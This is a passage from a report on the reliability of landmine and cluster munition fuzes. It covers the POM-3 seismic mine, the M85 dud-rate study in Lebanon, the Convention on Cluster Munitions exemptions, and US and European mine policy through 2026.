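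The governments disagreed little about the technical analysis. Germany had consulted 15 to 20 interested states, and the ICRC (2008) recalled that their common analysis was not a contested part of the text. The group's own report listed fuze design among the subjects still in dispute, but the ICRC was referring to an earlier draft. By the last draft, the disagreement seems to have been about whether to keep the detailed list or replace it with a general instruction. No major supporter appears to have insisted on binding fuze rules. Even Germany wanted binding rules only on how long mines stayed active and whether clearance teams could detect them, and was content with "best practice" on fuzes.

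Those two binding rules delayed everything else. Arms Control Today reported that Russia and China were the main obstacles and that Brazil and Pakistan also had concerns. Opponents argued that binding limits would weaken national defence for a marginal benefit, since anti-vehicle mines did limited humanitarian harm. But an ICRC paper for the CCW Group of Governmental Experts had described a single anti-vehicle mine in Mozambique that reportedly cut off two villages from the rest of their province for more than ten years.

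Russia also defended its mines in a 2006 paper for the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, arguing that fuzes which "reliably identify military vehicles" made mines highly selective and that experience in war confirmed this. Russia then analysed explosions that hit its military personnel in Chechnya. Anti-personnel mines and home-made devices caused the overwhelming majority of the losses, and other explosive objects only 12 percent. But casualties among soldiers cannot show how often a fuze ignored a civilian vehicle. To support its claim, Russia would have had to count the civilian vehicles that crossed its mines and how many of them set the mines off.

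Because the CCW works by consensus, the opponents could block a protocol. The Third Review Conference, in November 2006, made no progress on these mines and agreed only to keep discussing them, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. At the closing meeting, South Korea's delegate regretted that states "were not really even willing to negotiate". In November 2025, Germany was still asking for further consultations (Germany, 2025).

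### Footsteps and the POM-3

Engineers had meanwhile been working on fuzes that detect people. The 1996 study for the ICRC described acoustic sensors that the Soviet army used in Afghanistan to listen for footsteps. Each sensor was wired to a series of mines and fired them when someone came close enough. According to the study, seismic fuzes that would set off a mine for a human but not for an animal were probably under development, with all the circuitry inside the mine.

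It predicted that such fuzes would kill more civilians. An ordinary anti-personnel mine explodes only if someone steps on its pressure plate, but a seismic fuze could respond to someone several metres away. If it reacts within five metres, it covers a strip ten metres wide, about a hundred times the width of a 10-centimetre plate. A seismic fuze could therefore be more dangerous to villagers than a pressure plate, even if it is better at ignoring goats.

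Russia unveiled a mine of this kind, the POM-3 or "Medallion", in 2015. *Russian POM-3 anti-personnel landmines documented in Ukraine (2022)*, by the ordnance specialists F. and Jenzen-Jones, explains how it works. A rocket scatters the mines, which come down by parachute, and each mine's seismic sensor embeds itself in the ground on landing. The mine compares vibrations with stored signatures. If they resemble footsteps and are growing stronger, which suggests that someone is approaching, a small charge throws the warhead 1 to 1.5 metres into the air, where it explodes. Ukraine's General Staff gave a very similar account in Hromadske Radio's *russians use anti-personnel mines equip with seismic sensors* (2022).

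Ukrainian disposal technicians found POM-3 mines in the Kharkiv region on 28 March 2022, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Banned Antipersonnel Landmines* (2022). The mine can kill or injure people within about 16 metres and reportedly destroys itself after hours or days.

The claims made for the POM-3 went well beyond detecting footsteps. Defense Mirror's *Russia Develops Landmine With 'Electronic Brain'*, citing interviews with the mine's developers on the Russian channel Zvezda, reported that it could distinguish soldiers from civilians and would explode only when an armed person approached. Mikhail Zhukov, a department head at the institute involved, also said that the self-destruct time could be changed or cancelled remotely. If so, the army could turn a short-lived mine into a long-lived one after laying it, and testing the timer would not show how long a given mine would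 stay active.

F. and Jenzen-Jones found it "implausible" that the mine could tell soldiers from civilians, given what was publicly known about its sensors. They added that no independent source had established that artificial intelligence lets the mine recognise friendly soldiers. They did not base their judgement on tests of the mine, and they allowed that it might have a magnetic sensor or that its designers had planned one. Such a sensor could perhaps detect a soldier's rifle, but it could also detect a civilian's steel spade.

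The Ukrainian researchers Derepa, Leiko and colleagues (2022) described the sensing element more narrowly in *До питання створення зразків сейсмічних датчиків для мінного озброєння*, writing that it reacts to ground vibrations caused by a person walking, crawling or skiing. Soldiers and farmers both produce such vibrations when they cross a field.

The claim about animals is more credible. The New York Times report *New Russian land mine poses special risk in Ukraine* (2022) stated that the sensor can effectively distinguish animals from humans, though it cited no test. This ability does not protect the people who clear mines, because their footsteps are human too. James Cowan, head of the clearance charity HALO Trust, told the newspaper that his teams had no response to the threat and would need robots to deal with it from a distance.

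Some new electronic fuzes come with no claim that they can recognise targets. Fenix Insight's *Russian electronic fuze tested with anti-tank mine* (2025) describes a Russian fuze called Banderol, or "Parcel", fitted to a Danish anti-tank mine. Its accelerometer fires the mine when the mine moves, whatever the cause.

### From a signal to a lawful target

A fuze that fires when it detects a tank-like signal attacks only lawful targets if nothing except a tank gives that signal, every tank it detects is a lawful target at that moment, and the explosion would not cause excessive harm to civilians nearby. Engineers can work on the first condition by adding sensors, but a bulldozer might still set off a fuze that fires only when it detects great weight, tracks, a diesel engine and a large mass of steel.

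Better sensors of the same kind do not help with the other two conditions. An armoured ambulance is protected by law but can have the same chassis as a troop carrier. Attacking a tank crew that is surrendering is unlawful, but surrender does not change the tank's weight or magnetic field. A magnetic sensor also does not detect refugees walking beside the tank. In *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* (2012), Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, called trigger weight "a very poor proxy for military status" and argued that individual people have no inherent characteristics that mark them as soldiers or civilians.

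A mine's location can matter more than the quality of its fuze. Suppose a fuze responds to every tank and to 1 in 100 civilian vehicles. On a road where 1,000 civilian vehicles pass for every tank, ten civilian vehicles would set off a mine for each tank that did, so the chance that a given mine's first victim is civilian is 10 in 11. At a river crossing where ten tanks pass for every civilian vehicle, the chance with the same fuze is about 1 in 1,000.

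A serious defence of crude sensors is that a fuze that cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer may never need to, if the target type is narrow, such as heavy armoured vehicles, and civilians are absent. Clinton had defended the mines in Korea partly by arguing that no civilians lived among them. Article 36 accepted this logic, writing that the only ways to avoid striking civilians and combatants without distinction were to build a mechanism that does not respond to civilians or to keep civilians away. It considered the first extremely difficult, if not impossible, which made the second essential.

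A time limit removes the risk completely only if civilians stay out of the area while the mines are active. Keeping them out is hard in a war. Article 36 pointed out that fences and warning signs deteriorate and that people under enough pressure ignore them. The 2006 draft did not require armies to keep civilians out. Even its strictest version allowed anti-vehicle mines outside marked areas if the mines had a timer and a backup, and during fighting it called for minefields to be monitored or fenced only "to the extent feasible".

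An army that relies on this defence therefore needs evidence about the place as well as the fuze: who uses the road, whether the fence is still standing, and what happens when the front line moves and people start to flee. Proving-ground tests cannot provide this evidence, and it can go out of date while the mine is still active.

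## Cluster munitions with self-destruct fuzes and target sensors

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives called submunitions, which should explode when they land. Those that don't, called duds, can kill people for years, as old mines do. Manufacturers added self-destruct fuzes to reduce the number of duds, and claimed failure rates of about 1 percent or less. Researchers who searched strike sites in Lebanon after the 2006 war found rates of about 10 percent. The governments that banned cluster munitions in 2008 set no permitted dud rate, but they exempted weapons that release a few heavy submunitions, each designed to find its own target.

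### Dud rates in the 1991 Gulf War

American forces fired millions of submunitions in the 1991 Gulf War, in which they also scattered mines over Kuwait and Iraq. The Department of Defense had reported dud rates of 2 to 4 percent. According to GAO, the Army later estimated 8 percent overall. A bomb-disposal commander put the rate for some Army submunitions at 15 to 20 percent or more in the area one division had occupied. Specialists estimated 40 percent for Air Force submunitions that had landed in soft sand in one area.

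Nobody could check these estimates, because the Army had not recorded how many rounds of each type it fired or how many submunitions failed. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) therefore used results from lot acceptance tests, in which the Army fires a sample from each production lot before accepting the rest. Submunitions from 155 mm artillery shells had failed 2 to 2.8 percent of the time, and those from rockets 2 to 23 percent. At the rocket rates, a launcher's full load of 12 rockets could leave between 154 and 1,777 duds. The 23 percent rate came from rockets that testers had cooled to −25°F (about −32°C), so it is a poor guide to how rockets performed in a desert war.

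GAO warned that dud rates in combat might differ from those in acceptance tests, but it had no better measure. An Army study in July 2000 supported the warning. It found a dud rate of more than 14 percent for the M42 and M46, the submunitions in those artillery shells, at least five times the acceptance figure. Ageing may account for part of the increase.

The Army also did not always act on bad results. It normally rejected artillery lots with more than 5 percent duds, but for rockets 5 percent was only a goal. Over half of the 133 rocket lots in stock in August 1990 exceeded it. Planners had expected American troops to defend positions in Europe, where they would not have to cross ground they had just shelled. In 1991 troops did have to cross such ground, and GAO counted at least 25 American deaths from American submunitions.

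When two artillery lots tested in 1990 had dud rates above 40 percent, a testing document suggested that users could compensate by firing more. At a 40 percent dud rate, an army would have to fire about 162 submunitions to get as many explosions as from 100 with a 3 percent dud rate, and would leave about 65 duds instead of 3.

### How the M85's backup fuze works

Israel Military Industries developed the M85 submunition because the American types had high failure rates. King, Dullum and Østern studied it in *M85* (2007) because governments widely regarded it as the most reliable design. Colin King was a former British Army bomb-disposal officer, Ove Dullum was chief scientist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, and Grethe Østern worked for the mine-clearance charity Norwegian People's Aid. The Norwegian government paid for the study. It was leading the talks on a ban, but it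 also owned 53,000 cluster shells and had long defended their reliability.

A 155 mm shell holds 49 M85s, each weighing about 300 grams. As they leave the spinning shell, the spin pushes a locking pin out of each fuze, and a ribbon catches the air and unscrews the striker. A slide can then move the detonator under the striker, which arms the submunition and lights a slow-burning delay. On landing, the striker should hit the detonator. If that fails, the delay should fire the detonator 15 seconds after the delay was lit, normally 5 to 7 seconds after landing.

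The M85's self-destruct delay protects against fewer faults than the battery in an American mine, which runs down even if the timer fails. The delay starts only if the submunition arms, and it relies on the same detonator as the main fuze, so a jammed slide or a faulty detonator makes both fail.

### Tests on gravel and counts in olive groves

The table compares the British military's working assumption with test results and with the rates at the three strike sites in Lebanon where King and colleagues could establish one.

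| Source of the figure | Duds | Submunitions | Dud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British assumption in Iraq, 2003 | – | – | 0.74% |
| Test of British stock, 2005 | – | – | 2.3% |
| Norwegian test, lower propellant charge, 2006 | 58 | 6,272 | 0.92% |
| Norwegian test, higher propellant charge, 2006 | 46 | 3,136 | 1.47% |
| Lebanon, first site near Aytarun | 19 | At most 196 | At least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, second site near Aytarun | 17 | 147 | 11.5% |
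| Lebanon, Bafliyah | 6 | 49 | 12.2% |

The Norwegian test of 2006 produced 104 duds from 9,408 submunitions, or 1.11 percent, just above Norway's own limit of 1 percent. Sensors timed every explosion, so the testers could tell whether the main fuze or the backup self-destruct mechanism had caused it. The backup caused only 26 explosions. It failed in another nine submunitions, which had armed but not exploded. The self-destruct mechanism was therefore needed 35 times in the whole test, and it worked in 74 percent of those cases.

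Without the backup, the dud rate would have been 1.38 percent. The backup, on which some governments based their case for an exemption, lowered the rate by about a quarter of a percentage point. One reason the reduction was so small was that the main fuze nearly always worked on the range's hard gravel. It would have failed more often on soft ground, and 35 trials were too few to show how reliably the backup would have worked there.

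In Lebanon, the researchers had to work out how many submunitions had landed, because Israel had not released its firing records. Each shell left an empty casing and a heavy base unit. A clearance team searched the ground to a depth of 20 centimetres, mapped the duds and shell parts, and multiplied the number of shells by the 49 submunitions each carried. At the first site, they found four base units, one of which may have come from a shell that scattered its load elsewhere. They counted all four, which gave a lower dud rate than counting three. They also left out shells that had opened too low or not at all. At Bafliyah, this excluded 43 duds from three shells.

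These counts avoid the main weakness of the mine count in Kuwait, where nobody knew how many mines had fallen in the sector. The three sites together had 42 duds out of at most 392 submunitions, or about 11 percent. At the Norwegian test rate, the team would have found about four duds.

However, the sample was only eight shells, and the researchers learned of the sites because someone had reported duds there. At a dud rate of 1.11 percent, nearly 60 percent of shells would leave no duds, and the researchers would not have heard of strikes that left none. The average for Lebanon may therefore have been lower than 10 percent, and King and colleagues did not claim to have measured it. At another site, the Mines Advisory Group, a British clearance charity, estimated a rate of 1.5 to 3 percent after a partial search, though it expected a full search to find more duds.

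Selection cannot explain the results at the three sites, because a weapon with a 1 percent dud rate would almost never leave 42 duds from eight shells. Anecdotal evidence from Iraq also suggests a rate above 1 percent. A bomb-disposal expert who worked near Basra in 2003 recalled that British M85 shells usually left two or three duds each and sometimes four, which is 4 to 8 percent.

The M85 still did better than older types. The clearance coordination centre in southern Lebanon considered 25 percent a realistic dud rate for all the submunitions fired there, most of them American models without self-destruct fuzes. The study could not establish how much of the improvement came from the self-destruct backup and how much from better manufacture or newer stock.

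### Why combat rates were higher

King and colleagues argued that tests remove many of the causes of failure. On a range, crews are rested, shells have been stored properly, and no branches catch the ribbons. Gun crews in combat may also use larger propellant charges, which make the shell spin faster. The fuze of each M85 sits inside the base of the next, and a faster spin is more likely to bend the fuze as the bomblets separate. In the Norwegian test, the larger charge raised the dud rate by more than half. Some Israeli guns can fire with an even larger charge, but nobody outside the Israeli army knew which charges it had used in Lebanon.

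Several of these explanations fit Lebanon poorly. The study described conditions there as favourable, with mostly hard ground, good weather, professional crews under little fire, and well-kept ammunition. The state of the duds suggests that something else went wrong. In Norway, 9 of the 104 duds had armed, but in Lebanon about half had. Failures to arm therefore rose roughly fivefold, from 1 percent of submunitions to 5, while failures after arming rose about fiftyfold, from 0.1 percent to 5.

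Damage that stops a submunition from arming cannot explain that second increase. The researchers suspected faulty explosive parts in some of the armed duds. A US Army fuze specialist had warned that burning delays deteriorate with age, and the Israeli submunitions dated from 1990, so they were six or seven years older when fired than the Norwegian ones. The researchers thought this difference was too small to matter much. A defect in particular production lots would also fit the pattern, and testing Norwegian stock could not have revealed it.

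### The replies of makers and users

In February 2007, before the study appeared, Israel Military Industries told an Australian Senate inquiry that the M85 had a "hazardous dud rate of 0.06%". It compared this with United Nations figures of 20 to 40 percent for American submunitions. The comparison was misleading because the M85 figure counted only armed duds, whereas the UN figures counted all duds. The 0.06 percent figure was plausible as a test result, since armed duds made up about 0.1 percent of the submunitions fired in Norway, but in Lebanon they made up about 5 percent.

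Leaving out unarmed duds makes sense only if they are harmless. Norwegian scientists expected to confirm that they were when they put unarmed duds in cement mixers for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling and transport. Of 93 M85s, 18 exploded. American officials had also described mines that never armed as harmless. Those mines have electronic fuzes, so the M85 result does not directly apply to them, but it is a good reason to test such a claim before relying on it.

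Switzerland argued that technical changes made its version of the M85 different from the one used in Lebanon. King and colleagues answered that small design changes would not affect most causes of failure. Lithuania revived the argument in 2024, when it gave notice that it was leaving the cluster munitions treaty and cited "enhanced safety mechanisms and self-destruct mechanisms". Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), published with a new edition of the M85 study, replied that no cluster munition on the market or in development changed the study's main conclusions. A count of unexploded submunitions of a newer type at real strike sites would be better evidence than either statement.

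A low claimed dud rate can also change how soldiers behave. Human Rights Watch concluded that the promise of few duds had "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care with the M85. Sommaruga had feared the same effect from self-destructing mines.

### Design features instead of a percentage

Before the final negotiations in Dublin in May 2008, governments proposed several technical exceptions. Britain wanted to ban only submunitions that lacked a fail-safe mechanism such as self-destruction. Others suggested a maximum failure rate, such as 1 percent. In a separate draft for the CCW, Germany had proposed a 1 percent limit that counted only "dangerous" duds, which would have allowed weapons that left many more unarmed duds.

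The Convention on Cluster Munitions adopted none of these, and it bans the M85 along with older types. The M85 study had given negotiators reason to distrust claimed failure rates, because no practical test could show what the rate would be in combat, and even a true rate of 1 percent would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon. A low failure rate also does not protect people under the submunitions when they land.

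Article 2(2)(c) does contain a technical exemption. A weapon falls outside the ban if it has all five of these features:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

An inspector can check the number and weight of a shell's submunitions without firing it, and an M85 shell meets neither requirement. The limit on numbers also reduces the harm from unreliable fuzes. The German SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS, two artillery shells built to find armoured vehicles, each carry two submunitions. If 10 percent of submunitions failed, 100 of these shells would leave 20 duds, while 100 M85 shells, which carry 49 submunitions each, would leave 490.

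CCW members considered a looser alternative to the 2008 treaty, set out in the United Nations' *Draft Protocol on Cluster Munitions* (2011). It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed newer ones that met the criteria in a technical annex. States that could not comply immediately would have had up to twelve years to do so. The argument for it resembled the one for the 1996 mine rules, since it might have bound large military powers that had stayed out of the treaty. But it would have given new legal approval to weapons that most of the treaty's supporters had just agreed to destroy, and the conference did not adopt it.

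### Sensor-fuzed weapons and the CBU-105 in Yemen

Weapons that meet Article 2(2)(c) are sensor-fuzed. GICHD's *A Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2009) explains that such a submunition searches for a target with radar, infrared or similar sensors as it descends. It stays armed to attack if the sensors detect a target with enough confidence, and destroys itself in the air if they have not done so by a set height. A trial over an empty range should therefore test the self-destruct mechanism every time, which the M85 trials rarely did.

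Even some strong critics of cluster munitions accept these weapons. Norwegian People's Aid lists them among the alternatives that armies should buy. These weapons can attack individual vehicles without covering a whole field in explosives, and they leave far fewer objects for a child to pick up.

There is less evidence that these submunitions select the right vehicle. GICHD reported that targeted anti-armour submunitions had only a "limited ability to differentiate between military and civilian vehicles" and that there was very little data on their performance in combat. The treaty requires each submunition to engage a "single target object", but not to recognise whether that object is military. Like the 2006 draft on anti-vehicle mines, it sets no maximum false positive rate.

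Testing is also expensive. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that the dud rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a failure. Each shell carries two submunitions, so testers would have to fire about 150 shells, and King and colleagues considered live testing on this scale prohibitively expensive. These trials would measure only the dud rate. Testers would need separate trials with buses and tractors on the range to learn how often the sensors mistake them for tanks.

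The CBU-105, an American bomb, releases ten canisters, each holding four disc-shaped warheads called skeets, which search for vehicles with their own sensors. Its 40 skeets put it well over the treaty's limit, so the treaty bans it for members even though its technology resembles that of the exempt weapons. A coalition led by Saudi Arabia dropped CBU-105s in Yemen from 2015. American export rules required a dud rate of no more than 1 percent, but Human Rights Watch found canisters with unexploded skeets still attached. The United States suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia in 2016.

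These finds prove that some of the weapons malfunctioned, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many fell at each site. As with mines from a bad lot, the failures are not independent, because when a canister does not release its load, up to four skeets fail together. The finds provide little evidence of how well the sensors distinguish military from civilian vehicles, because a skeet still in its canister could not have selected a target.

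### The 2.35 percent claim for Ukraine

In July 2023 the United States agreed to send Ukraine 155 mm cluster shells. Brigadier General Pat Ryder, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the Pentagon would exclude older variants with dud rates above 2.35 percent and choose shells "for which we have recent testing data", according to PBS's *Pentagon holds briefing amid reports U.S. will send cluster munitions to Ukraine*. The next day, Under Secretary of Defense Colin Kahl said the dud rate was below 2.35 percent for the American shells and 30 to 40 percent for Russian cluster munitions, Inside Defense reported. If the Russian figure came from battlefields and the American one from tests, the comparison exaggerated the difference.

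Even a dud rate of 2.35 percent was too high for a normal export. Defense Daily's *Cluster Munitions Under Consideration For Ukraine Have Dud Rate Below 2.35%* compared it with the 1 percent limit that Congress had written into law and President Biden waived. Supporters of the decision argued that Ukraine was short of ordinary shells, would use the cluster munitions on its own territory, and faced an enemy already firing such weapons there.

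At the stated rate, 100,000 submunitions would leave up to 2,350 duds. At the rate of more than 14 percent that the Army reported in 2000 for the M42 and M46, they would leave more than 14,000. The department may have avoided the worst lots by choosing its shells carefully, as Ryder promised. But its figure came from tests, and the M85 had failed about ten times as often at the Lebanese sites as in Norway. The ratio may differ in Ukraine, where soft soil and thick vegetation could raise the dud rate and better-chosen stock could lower it.

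Casualty figures cannot settle the question. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a summary of a yearly report by campaigners, records at least 927 people killed or injured by cluster munitions in Ukraine in 2025. That total includes casualties from both attacks and duds, and both armies have used these weapons. A survey like the one in Lebanon, which matched duds to the remains of the shells that had carried them, could produce a dud rate for the American shells wherever clearance teams can work safely.

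In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye, partly through a company in Bulgaria, a party to the 2008 treaty banning these weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) lists 112 full members of the treaty and reports no confirmed use by any of them since it was adopted. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first member to leave. Mines Action Canada reports that Israel has resumed producing cluster munitions under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense.

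## The return of the self-destruct argument, 2004 to 2026

The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and it has changed its policy on self-destructing anti-personnel mines every few years since 2004. Officials gradually dropped the word "smart" and began calling the mines "non-persistent". In 2020 they put the chance of a mine staying active too long at 6 in 1 million, but did not say which tests, if any, the figure came from. Five European countries left the treaty in 2025 and 2026, and at least one of them, Finland, plans to start with simple mines.

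### From "smart" to "non-persistent"

The official definition of "non-persistent" depends on how a mine is built, not how well it works. The Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, defines persistent mines as those that "do not incorporate self-destruction mechanisms and self-deactivation features". All others are non-persistent. A mine whose timer and backup had both failed would still count as non-persistent, even if it killed someone years later.

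American policy changed as follows:

- February 2004: President George W. Bush decides to stop using persistent mines of every kind by 2010 and to keep developing self-destructing ones, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Trump Administration Is Right to Correct U.S. Landmine Policy* recounts. His government cites more than 67,000 tests without a self-destruct failure.
- 2014: President Obama ends the production and purchase of anti-personnel mines and limits their use to the Korean Peninsula, according to the Stimson Center. The limits do not depend on timers, so they need no failure rate.
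- January 2020: President Trump cancels Obama's limits. The armed forces may now develop, produce and use mines anywhere if they are non-persistent, Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2020) explains. The Pentagon gives the figure of 6 in 1 million.
- June 2022: President Biden restores the limits, again with an exception for Korea. Landmine Monitor's *United States* points out that non-persistent mines get no exemption.
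- November 2024: Biden makes an exception to his own policy and sends anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.
- December 2025: Trump cancels Biden's policy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issues an interim one with no geographic limits and no failure rate.

The military argument hardly changed between 2020 and 2025. In *Landmine Policy*, the Pentagon statement announcing the 2020 decision, Vic Mercado argued that mines let a small force delay, divert or stop a larger one, and that giving them up would lead to American deaths. In 2025 Hegseth reused whole sentences from a memo on the 2020 policy by his predecessor Mark Esper, quoted in The Washington Times (2022).

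Hegseth's interim policy is stricter than Amended Protocol II in that it requires every mine, including anti-vehicle and hand-laid ones, to have a timer of 30 days or less and a self-deactivating backup. But neither sets a permitted failure rate for anti-vehicle mines. Hegseth asked his staff to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days, which meant early March 2026. A month after that deadline, Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) was still asking him what the current policy was.

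### The basis for six in a million

In the questions and answers attached to Mercado's statement, the Pentagon put the chance that an American mine would still be active after a "pre-determined period" at 6 in 1 million. Task & Purpose reported that Mercado was referring to Gator mines. At that rate, the roughly 117,000 Gators dropped in 1991 would most likely have left one live mine or none.

It is less clear which failure the figure measures. The "pre-determined period" could be the timer setting, which may be only four hours, or the months a battery takes to run down. The Christian Science Monitor's *Land mines are back* described the figure as the odds that a mine would fail to self-deactivate, which suggests the longer period. If so, the battery backup makes the claim believable, but a claim about the timer alone would need much more evidence.

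By the rule of three, it takes about 500,000 trials without a failure to support a failure rate of 6 in 1 million from test results alone. The Americans had reported 66,258, about an eighth of that number. A programme of that size would have had about a two in three chance of recording no failures if the true rate were 6 in 1 million, and still about a one in twenty chance if it were 45 in 1 million.

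The rates the Pentagon gave in 2002 for the timer and the battery implied that fewer than one mine in a billion would stay live, if the two failed independently. The 2020 rate is at least 6,000 times higher, so it presumably came from a new calculation, perhaps a more cautious one that allowed for shared faults. Mercado's statement does not include the number of mines tested, the test dates or the method. When the Monitor's reporter raised the figure, Mercado said, "That's pretty good. Can we make it better? We can make it better."

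Only a very large error in the figure would matter under Amended Protocol II. Even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, 600 mines in a million would stay live, and the protocol allows 1,000.

The age of the mines is a better reason for doubt. The United States last made anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, according to an article on ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian news service. Even the newest in its stockpile are more than 25 years old, close to the usual shelf life of about 30 years. A mine with an old battery should mostly go dead early or never arm, but a deteriorated timer circuit could be more dangerous.

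The armed forces should have data on this. In January 2020 the Department of Defense ordered them to maintain a "robust stockpile surveillance program", with particular attention to whether self-destruction and self-deactivation still worked, and Hegseth repeated the order in 2025. The results do not appear to be public. The 2004 total of more than 67,000 tests was only slightly higher than the 2002 count, so it probably covers mostly the same tests. Because no later American policy statement gives a new count, the published evidence for these mines is still more than twenty years old.

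### Safer mines and safe mines

Human Rights Watch had set out the main objections in a 2004 position paper, *Self-Destructing Mines Still Pose Significant Risks for Civilians*. It conceded that a mine that self-destructs fairly soon is, in theory, better than one that lasts for decades. But it argued that such a mine is still unsafe, for reasons that a lower failure rate would only partly address.

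Before its timer runs out, a self-destructing mine can kill a civilian as easily as any other mine. Armies also scatter these mines in large numbers and at random. The average Gator minefield measures 650 by 200 metres, or 13 hectares, according to an Army report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Troops who drop mines from an aircraft cannot fence the area first.

Human Rights Watch also expected clearance to take as long and cost as much as before, or more. If one timer in 10,000 fails, a field of 1,000 armed mines has about a 1 in 10 chance of containing a mine that failed to self-destruct. A clearance team still has to search all 13 hectares, because nobody knows whether the field contains such a mine. The search may be quicker than for buried mines, since scatterable mines usually lie on the surface, but grass and sand can hide them after a few months.

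Some people in mine clearance thought campaigners took this reasoning too far. In February 2020 Canadian campaigners said it was "not important" whether mines were indiscriminate for a month or a decade. Robin Collins (2020), in *it doesn't matter whether mines last weeks or decades?*, asked an email forum of clearance specialists whether they agreed. Collins wanted a complete ban but believed every deminer would rather face mines that usually switch off.

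Bob Keeley largely supported him. Keeley said that deminers would follow the same drills whether a field held one live mine or a hundred, but that fewer live mines would lower their overall risk. He thought it clear that 1,000 mines with timers that worked 90 percent of the time were less dangerous than 1,000 without timers. The 100 that failed would still be more dangerous than no mines at all.

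Another specialist, Andy Smith, agreed about mines that do self-destruct. He was more worried about mines that go dead and stay on the ground, because people may pick them up thinking they are harmless. Smith wrote that most civilian victims after a war are young males, and that many of them handle explosives deliberately. Under the 1996 limits, up to 1 in 100 unexploded mines may still be live after 120 days. At that rate, a boy who collected 20 of them would have about an 18 percent chance of picking up at least one live mine.

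If only one unexploded mine in a hundred is live, people would have to handle or step on them about a hundred times as often for the number of accidents to stay the same. Smith also warned that extreme temperatures might reactivate a dead mine by recharging one of its components. That could explain why former CMS employees remembered duds exploding in the heat of Kuwait, but neither Smith nor the employees cited a test.

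Rae McGrath, who had worked in both clearance and the ban campaign, defended the campaigners' wording. He imagined a farmer who finds a mine in an irrigation ditch and learns from a former soldier that it has deactivated. The farmer goes back to work and steps on an older mine that never switches off. Armies often leave several kinds of mine in the same ground, so a farmer who knows that one kind is reliable still knows little about the next thing he finds.

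Few others joined the discussion, so it does not show what deminers in general thought. Much of the disagreement was about what to compare self-destructing mines with. Timers clearly help if an army would otherwise lay long-lived mines. But American forces had laid almost no mines since 1991, and when an army would otherwise lay none, every self-destructing mine adds to the danger.

### Mines for Ukraine

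In November 2024 the United States began supplying Ukraine with anti-personnel mines. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said the Ukrainians needed weapons to slow Russian forces (Mutalov 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). The mines were non-persistent, and the delivery ended a 32-year pause in American exports, according to FCNL, a Quaker lobby group. The United States supplied more in December. It was unclear whether Trump had continued the transfers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

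As a member of the Mine Ban Treaty, Ukraine had promised not to acquire such mines, with or without timers. It later announced that it was suspending the treaty. The other members rejected this, because the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a country withdraw during an armed conflict.

Human Rights Watch reported that photos and videos on social media increasingly suggested Ukrainian forces were using anti-personnel mines, though the scale was unknown. The images cannot show how many American mines stayed active after their timers expired.

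### Leaving the Mine Ban Treaty

The five countries that left are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, all of which border Russia. Finland gave notice on 10 July 2025 and left in January 2026. Poland left on 20 February 2026. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said Poland wanted to be able to mine its borders within 48 hours of a threat, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland and Lithuania set to produce anti-personnel mines*.

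Finland's plans differ most clearly from the American argument. Militarnyi's *Finland to Begin Purchasing and Manufacturing Anti-Personnel Mines in 2026* reported that the first mines Finland buys will be simple, cheap and easy to use. Finland will consider automatic neutralisation, remote control and advanced sensors later. Lithuania also planned to start production in 2026, according to United24 Media's *Finland to Reintroduce Anti-Personnel Mines After Ottawa Treaty Withdrawal in 2026*, and Poland was looking to restart its own. None of these reported plans includes a promised failure rate or a test standard.

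Amended Protocol II still sets a legal minimum. The United Nations lists all five as members, along with Russia, Ukraine and the United States, so any anti-personnel mines they scatter must meet the 1996 limits. Hand-laid mines need no timer inside a fenced and guarded area, so a permanent minefield on the Finnish border could lawfully consist of simple, long-lived mines. A country that mines its border in 48 hours will find it harder to put up fences in time, and without them its anti-personnel mines need timers and backups.

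The protocol's members would struggle to check any of this. Only 68 of the 107 members filed an annual report for their November 2025 conference, although all five departing countries did. The conference could not reach consensus on its agenda.

Opponents of the withdrawals also made claims without giving numbers. In June 2025 the ICRC (2025) published a statement by its president that non-persistent mines "often fail to self-destruct", but the statement included no failure rate or source. Its other points were easier to support: such mines are lethal while active, they still have to be cleared, and the governments that wrote the 1997 ban deliberately included them in it.

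Human Rights Watch reported in November 2026 that new use, production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines had contributed to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the highest total since 2020. The total does not show what share of these casualties came from mines with timers.

### Reported use in Iran

In March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, images appeared of what looked like Gator anti-vehicle mines in Kafari, a village near Shiraz. According to *Is The U.S. Dropping Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?* (Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway, 2026), a video showed at least three of them about two kilometres from the reported entrance to an underground missile base. The mines could block mobile launchers and the heavy machinery Iran needed to reopen bombed tunnels.

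The United States is the only country in the war known to own such mines, but its Central Command declined to say whether it had used them. The Open Source Munitions Portal's *OSMP2232* (2026) used the remains of a square adaptor to identify one mine as air-delivered. If American aircraft dropped them, this was probably the first use of Gators in combat since 1991.

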